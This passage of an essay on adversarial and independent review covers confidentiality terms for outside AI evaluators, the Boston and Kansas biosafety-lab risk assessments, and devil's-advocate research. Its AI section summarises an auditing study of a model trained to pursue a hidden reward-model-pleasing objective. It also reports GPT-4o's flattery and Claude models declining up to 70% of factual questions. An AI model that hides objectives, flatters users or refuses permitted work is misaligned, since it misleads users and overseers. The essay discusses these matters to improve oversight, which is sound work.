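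OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

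This rule would prevent Apollo from publishing a mistaken rumour, but it would also prevent it from publishing a true account of a conversation that left no written record. Readers would learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, and would have to guess whether the statement concerned a minor delay or a failed safety test. If its agreement allows, Apollo could reduce the problem by stating how serious the unconfirmed matter would be if true.

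Transluce can't share its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. These are often a developer's most capable models. Because outsiders can't test them, the public depends on an evaluator more for these models than for released ones, but it will learn less about them.

### Secrets worth keeping, and three dismissals

The companies have real reasons for such limits, since a detailed report could help competitors or people who want to misuse a model. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, says the companies feared that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to their rivals. Reuters' sources said that, as late as October 5, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled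 their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

An evaluator can also lose secrets through poor security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems. It believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, the strictest of which limits information to a closed group inside METR. For the Anthropic project, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other things can't see what the embedded team sees.

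Separating teams in this way protects secrets and weakens the evaluation very little. Reuters says the companies also discussed two measures that would weaken it more. One was to have company staff watch the evaluators as they work, but an employee is unlikely to describe a manager's mistake in front of an observer. The other was to bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would make leaks less likely, but it would also use up the small supply of qualified people faster and make it harder for evaluators to notice that one company does something much worse than another.

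Employees can also put a company's secrets at risk by sharing too much. OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. According to thezvi, the three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

The three researchers argue that the November agreements make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants, and that the company has retreated from Altman's promise of access like an employee's. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

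Both accounts could be true. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule, and OpenAI may also be giving evaluators too little. An outsider can't settle the first point without knowing what the researchers shared, with whom, and what permission they had. But whether or not the dismissals were fair, they give employees who aren't sure what the rules permit a strong reason to tell evaluators less than the rules allow. OpenAI could limit the damage by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

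### What the rules require

Infobae reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike banks, though, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their checkers and negotiate over which records those checkers may read. They could also end the arrangements if they wished.

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement by METR that its work with developers had been informal, and that outside evaluators needed formal arrangements and commitments on access. Under a new arrangement, Anthropic has agreed to provide much of this to one evaluator.

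Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their most capable models, and to give them adequate access, information and time. But the developer chooses the evaluator. It can also skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to another that it has already shown to be safe, or if it has searched early and can't find anyone suitable. Both exceptions are understandable when there are so few evaluators. But a developer could abuse the second by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept, so the regulator should look at the terms as well as the search.

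An early version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. A developer could still have picked the most lenient approved organisation. Gujarat's old system suggests that this would be a serious weakness unless the state also assigned the certifier or repeated a sample of its checks. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public be able to report their misconduct. This would make it harder for a bad auditor to keep finding work, but a register alone wouldn't change who hires the auditor.

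AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. By Anthropic's account, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the Accord, and thezvi considers it plausible that the agreements satisfy those commitments. If they do, a company can keep the pledge while choosing its own evaluators, deciding which staff they may talk to, and limiting them to questions it has agreed to.

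## Reviewers assigned to argue against approval

An evaluator that takes no money from the applicant, reads every document and publishes freely can still miss a serious problem because nobody made it responsible for finding one. A reviewer who has to decide whether an application is acceptable can stop reading once it looks acceptable. On a committee of ten, every member might also reasonably skip checking the vector's design because each thinks somebody else has probably done it.

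In an adversarial review, a reviewer's job is to find the strongest case against approval. Even if the application looks fine, that reviewer has to check for problems that aren't obvious.

### Why two partisans can search harder than one neutral investigator

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason why hiring one fair-minded investigator to gather the evidence on both sides can fail. In the paper's model, a decision-maker pays other people to look for evidence, which nobody can forge. The decision-maker can't see how hard they look and can reward them only according to the decision that follows.

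Suppose a biosafety committee assigns an experiment to level 2 unless it sees strong evidence for level 1 or level 3, but not both. Searching for evidence for one of those two levels costs $3,000 in labor and succeeds 30% of the time.

A flat fee gives the investigator no reason to work, because the committee can't tell a failed search from no search. So the committee offers a bonus if the evidence moves it away from level 2. An investigator who searches one side has a 30% chance of the bonus. Searching both sides raises the chance only to 42% (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), because if both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the committee stays at level 2. The second search takes $3,000 of work and adds 12 percentage points, so it is worth doing only if the bonus is at least $25,000.

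Now suppose the committee hires two people. One earns a bonus only if the committee moves up to level 3, and the other only if it moves down to level 1. Each has a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) of earning the bonus if they search and no chance if they don't, so a bonus of about $14,300 is enough to make searching worthwhile.

| | One neutral investigator | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus needed | $25,000 | About $14,300 each |
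| Chance of paying it | 42% | 21% each |
| Average total pay | $10,500 | $6,000 |
| Cost of the work | $6,000 | $6,000 |

The advocates are no cleverer or more honest than the neutral investigator, but the investigator can lose a bonus by searching both sides, because evidence for one side can cancel evidence for the other. If each search succeeded at least half the time, a second search would not raise the chance of a bonus, so no bonus, however large, would persuade the investigator to do both. An investigator who did find evidence for both sides would also be tempted to hide the evidence for one of them.

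The committee could avoid some of this by paying for the evidence itself. A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, extends the model to such contracts and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

In a real review, the principal investigator already argues for approval without any bonus, so the committee only has to find someone to argue against it.

But the argument assumes that both sides are about equally able to search for problems. Suppose that 20% of proposals are dangerous and that a critic finds the problem in 70% of those. If the critic finds nothing, the chance that the proposal is dangerous falls to 7%. A critic with two days and no laboratory might find the problem only 10% of the time, and then finding nothing lowers the chance only to 18%. A decision-maker might be equally reassured in both cases, even though the second result is very weak evidence of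 safety. An AI developer can spend months preparing the case for a release, so this imbalance is likely unless somebody plans against it.

The argument also fails if the critic can't get the evidence. A larger bonus won't help a critic find a worrying pilot result that exists only in the principal investigator's notebook. Advocates may also hide evidence. A critic who learns that a feared hazard isn't real has no reason to say so, but the applicant usually knows the work well enough to point this out. If the applicant hides something, the critic often doesn't know enough to reveal it.

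### Boston: a better assessment and the same decision

Committees of outside scientists have twice strongly criticized the risk assessment for a planned high-containment laboratory. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, appointed both committees. Their job was to look for faults in the assessment and judge whether it was sound. They were not asked to argue against the laboratory itself, so the reviews were not purely adversarial.

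In 2003, NIH gave Boston University's medical centre $128 million towards a laboratory in the city's South End that would include a level 4 suite. NIH usually supervises biosafety committees, but it was the sponsor of this project. In 2006, a state court threw out Massachusetts' approval of the project's environmental report, and NIH then drafted a new risk assessment. Boston University's *Scientists Fault Report on NEIDL* reports that NIH had found the South End at least as safe as sites in less populated areas.

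Massachusetts asked the National Research Council to review NIH's draft risk assessment for the Boston biodefense lab. In November 2007 the council's committee called the draft "not sound and credible". CIDRAP News' *Panel faults NIH risk assessment for Boston biodefense lab* (2007) describes the main complaints. NIH had modelled Ebola, monkeypox, Sabia and Rift Valley fever viruses, but the committee wanted it to model agents that spread more easily from person to person. The committee also said NIH had concentrated on accidents involving one or a few laboratory workers and paid too little attention to equipment failure, security breaches and deliberate attacks.

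The choice of viruses could have determined the result of the comparison between sites before anyone ran the model. Suppose an infected person passes a virus to an average of 0.2 others in a city and 0.1 in the countryside. One infected worker then leads to an average of 1.25 cases in the city and 1.11 in the countryside, counting the worker, so the location hardly matters. If the virus is eight times as contagious, each infected person passes it to an average of 1.6 others in the city and 0.8 in the countryside. The rural outbreak still dies out, after an average of five cases, but the urban one can grow into an epidemic. An assessment that leaves out the more contagious agents will tend to find that a city is as safe as anywhere else.

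NIH conceded little at first. The agency's *NIH Outlines Next Steps to Address Safety Concerns* quotes its director, Elias Zerhouni, saying that all the analyses so far showed "extremely low" risks. But NIH set up a panel of outside experts, hired new contractors and let the National Research Council's committee review the work while it was under way.

The committee continued to find problems with the contractors' work. According to the National Research Council's *Continuing Assistance to the National Institutes of Health* (2011), it found their plans suitable in April 2010 but could not endorse their first analyses as scientifically sound when it saw them that September. Boston University's *NRC Finds Flaws in Draft of NEIDL Risks* reports that the committee objected, among other things, to the contractors' use of expert opinion where they had no data on the 13 pathogens. By late 2011 the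 committee had a 1,700-page draft, which it called a "substantial improvement", but it still had reservations, including about the decision not to model what would happen if somebody carried a pathogen out on a contaminated object.

The final version of July 2012 ran to more than 2,700 pages, according to NIH's *Reader's Guide* (2012). The contractors considered about 300 events that might lead to a loss of containment, and analysed four kinds in detail: a needlestick, a release from a centrifuge, an earthquake and transport accidents. They also assumed that some other things would go wrong, such as a worker failing to notice or report a needle injury. In the Federal Register's *Supplemental Record of Decision* (2013), NIH concluded that the risk to the public was very low and found no statistically significant difference between the three sites. It reaffirmed its original decision to help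 pay for the laboratory.

Five years of criticism left NIH's conclusion unchanged but much better supported. In 2007, NIH had no good way of knowing whether a contagious virus would make the South End a bad choice, and by 2012 it had at least examined the question. The committee had never claimed that the laboratory was dangerous. Its chair, John Ahearne, stressed that it had judged only the quality of the assessment. But NIH had strong reasons to reach the same answer again, because it had already paid for the building, which was about 70% complete when the first review came out. The Boston case can't show whether NIH would have changed its mind if the new assessment had come out badly.

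### Kansas: from 70% to 0.11%

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted to replace an old animal-disease laboratory on uninhabited Plum Island, off New York, with a larger one in Manhattan, Kansas. The new laboratory would study foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads very easily among cattle and pigs, and about 9.5% of US cattle live within 200 miles of the Kansas site. Congress barred DHS from committing construction money until the National Research Council had reviewed a risk assessment for the site.

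DHS wrote in 2010 that the laboratory would bring "extremely low risk" compared with the risk of the disease arriving from elsewhere. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) pointed out that DHS had never estimated that second risk, and had not added up its own figures over the laboratory's expected life of 50 years. The council's committee added them up and found a nearly 70% chance that an escaped virus would cause an infection outside the laboratory, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion.

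This mistake is easy to make or overlook. A 70% chance over 50 years is about 2.4% a year, and a reader who sees only small annual figures for separate escape routes may not notice how much risk they add up to over decades. The committee needed only the applicant's own numbers to find the problem.

The committee thought the true risk could be even higher because DHS had left out several factors. Daily washing of large animal pens would throw far more virus into the air than DHS had assumed. The designers had omitted backup air filters to save money, although the standard biosafety manual strongly recommends them. The National Academies' *Consideration of Site-Specific Risk and Mitigation Factors*, a chapter of the same report, adds that DHS had not considered a veterinary college next door, full of animals that could catch the disease, or a nearby 52,200-seat football stadium.

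Congress told DHS to redo the assessment and withheld the money a second time. The results of the new assessment, released in February 2012, were very different.

| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure covers | An outbreak caused by the two riskiest routes of escape | An accidental release caused by any of 142 events |
| Chance over 50 years | About 70% | About 0.11% |
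| Most likely cause | Human error, with virus carried out on people or objects | Earthquakes and tornadoes |
| Committee's verdict | "not entirely adequate or valid" | "technically inadequate in critical respects" |

The second figure covers more events and a less serious outcome, so it should have been higher than the first, other things being equal. Instead it was more than 600 times lower. In the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012), the committee accepted that a more complete building design might explain part of the fall, and it praised DHS for using better methods. But it thought that DHS had applied those methods using assumptions that made the risk look artificially low.

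For at least one route of escape, DHS assumed that its staff would make several times fewer errors than similar workers in similar laboratories, and gave little justification. It also estimated that natural disasters were about 20 times more likely than the laboratory's own operations to release foot-and-mouth virus. By that estimate, the chance that human error or equipment failure would release the virus during the laboratory's 50-year life was roughly 0.005%, or 1 in 19,000. A laboratory escape caused a foot-and-mouth outbreak in Britain in 2007.

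DHS also treated failures as independent. Suppose virus escapes only if a filter and an alarm both fail, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both happen one time in 10,000. But if one bad maintenance visit can break both, so that the alarm fails half the times the filter does, both fail one time in 200, which is 50 times as often.

Slightly optimistic assumptions can produce a large error when they are multiplied together. The National Research Council noted that DHS had described its values as conservative, although some seemed too low by a factor of ten or a hundred. If an analyst multiplies three values that are each ten times too low, the result is 1,000 times too low. A reviewer who checks the assumptions one at a time and finds each only a little optimistic may therefore approve the whole calculation.

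The committee thought DHS had greatly overestimated, rather than underestimated, the danger from earthquakes, partly because DHS had used a kind of shaking that mostly threatens taller buildings. This makes the committee's other criticisms more believable, because a critic who wanted only to stop the laboratory would not have mentioned it.

The committee offered no risk estimate of its own and said the building plans appeared sound. It concluded only that the assessment was an insufficient basis for judging the risk. The government went on to build the laboratory. The law had required DHS to wait until the review was complete, but not to satisfy the reviewers.

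### Does the critic have to mean it?

The National Research Council's experts could say what they believed, but an appointed devil's advocate may have to argue a case they don't believe. Psychologists have tested whether assigning dissent in this way works.

In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise the research similarly and report that dialectical inquiry also beat the expert approach. In dialectical inquiry, the critic builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions instead of just attacking the original. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared the two methods in 25 groups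 on a complicated planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer.

This supports adversarial review, since bad assumptions were what went wrong in Kansas. But these experiments compare a devil's advocate only with an expert's recommendation or another assigned method. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether a devil's advocate is as effective as someone who really disagrees.

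Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant favoured low compensation in a case and learned that two other people agreed. A third person either agreed or argued for high compensation. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, and others knew that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. Both conditions used the same prewritten arguments, so only the participants' belief about the dissenter differed. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate seemed to make people think of more reasons for the view they already held, instead of considering other views.

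*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the role, one whose real opinion didn't, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. Measured by the number and quality of the solutions people came up with, the sincere dissenter did better than all three. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

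Giving the role to somebody who already has doubts may not be enough, because people discounted the first kind of devil's advocate even though they knew that the person believed what they were arguing. A committee might do better to ask for sincere objections first, and appoint a critic only if it gets none.

However, Nemeth measured how dissent changes other people's thinking, and a reviewer also needs facts. If a devil's advocate adds up DHS's figures and gets 70%, the sum is right whether or not they sincerely oppose approval. So it should matter less that a critic is playing a role when they can bring new evidence or a calculation that others can repeat, and more when they have only the same form as everyone else and a list of worries.

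### What critics of AI models have been able to see

Some OpenAI testers had sincere doubts about the GPT-4o update, but nobody was assigned to turn those doubts into evidence. A designated critic could have followed up by spending a few days asking the model for its opinion of bad ideas, then shown examples of its flattery to the people deciding on the release.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team does something like this by looking for weaknesses in the company's own safety work. It reviewed the 2025 report on sabotage and accepted the main conclusion. Anthropic published that review as well as METR's. Internal critics can read internal messages and ask colleagues what went wrong with a test, which most outsiders can't do. But they work for the applicant and may want to keep working there. An employer can reduce this conflict of interest by publishing the criticism in full and keeping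 the release team out of the critics' performance reviews.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 also includes an assessment by Claude. A model may well spot a gap in an argument, and asking it takes almost no effort. But if the model had the hidden aims that the report is meant to rule out, its assessment would not be trustworthy.

A competitor has a stronger motive to find faults. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results in August. Each company relaxed some safeguards for the other's tests. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often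 and made more mistakes.

The exchange was useful because each company had built its tests without knowing which tasks would be difficult for the other's models. But two companies that test each other may be lenient with each other, as colleagues on an IBC may. The companies tested models that were already on sale, so the results came too late to affect those releases. Each company mostly sent prompts to the other's models and read the answers, and neither let the other inspect how it had trained its models.

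*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment that suggests how much this limit can matter. During training, an automated scorer called a reward model rates a model's answers, and such scorers have quirks. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it predicted these scorers would rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it.

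| Teams | What they could see | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams | The model, its internal workings and its training data | All three |
| One team | Only the model's answers to prompts | No |

The successful teams searched the training data, studied the model's internal activity and tried to make it behave oddly. The fourth team could do only the last of these.

With only four teams, if one failed for reasons unrelated to access, such as bad luck or less skill, there was a 25% chance that it would be the team with the least access. The researchers had also planted the objective partly by training the model on documents that described the scorers' quirks, so anyone who could search the training data had evidence to find. If a model picked up a bad objective by accident, its training data might contain no such documents, so the experiment probably overstates how useful training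 data is for finding real faults.

Still, access is a more plausible explanation than luck, because one would expect the fourth team to fail. A model whose objective is to please will behave well in most conversations, and its answers don't reveal why. A biosafety committee's critic who has only the protocol is in much the same position as the fourth team.

### Slow, hostile or a ritual

Adversarial review takes time, but in Kansas both reviews took less than a year. DHS delivered its first assessment in June 2010, and the committee published its criticism that same year. The five years in Boston include lawsuits and the time NIH needed to redo its assessment. If the applicant's work is bad, most of the delay comes from redoing it, which is hard to blame on the critic.

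Critics can save time by starting early. In March 2010, before DHS did the Kansas assessment, the committee privately sent comments on the plan, and DHS accepted most of them. A critic who helps with the plan may find it harder to attack the result, but the Boston committee approved the contractors' plan and still rejected their first analyses within five months. An institution should assign a critic to a request to lower containment for a dangerous agent, but a routine level 1 protocol can do without one.

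The worry about hostility is harder to resolve. Scientists have to go on working together after the meeting, and at Virginia Tech an untenured chair had to confront his seniors. An assigned role makes this easier, because the PI knows that the critic had to object to something and that another member will have the role next month. But Nemeth's experiments suggest that people discount an assigned critic's objection for the same reason. I expect the protection to be worth more when the critic is junior and the objection can be checked against evidence, and the discount to matter more when the objection rests on judgement.

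Reviewers also don't need to be hostile to an applicant to criticize its risk assessments. The Kansas committee called DHS's assessments inadequate, but in the same reports it commended the department's effort and agreed that the country needed the laboratory.

The objection I find most convincing is that adversarial review can become a ritual, in which the committee listens to the critic and then approves the proposal with more confidence than before. That would be worse than having no critic, and it is a real possibility given the experiment in which a devil's advocate strengthened people's existing views. A decision-maker who only has to hear the critic can ignore everything the critic found. DHS had to wait for the National Research Council's review, but nobody had to explain in writing why a 0.11% estimate that the council had rejected was good enough to justify construction.

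The applicant should have to reply in writing to each serious objection. Before approving anything, the decision-maker should have to say which side was right and why. Written replies let readers see when an applicant has evaded a question. For example, a reader who sees that METR had to ask OpenAI twice about its criteria for "High" capability knows that this question is still open. If an accident happens later, people can also check the record to see whether anyone predicted it and what reason the decision-maker gave for going ahead.

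For the invented MYC protocol, this could take an afternoon. One member reads the form, visits the laboratory and writes half a page arguing that level 2 isn't enough. The best argument is probably that nobody has tested the batches for virus that can reproduce. The PI replies that the four-plasmid design makes such virus very unlikely, or offers to test a batch. The committee then records whether it accepts the design argument or wants the test. Either way, it has had to decide a question it could have skipped if it had only read the form.
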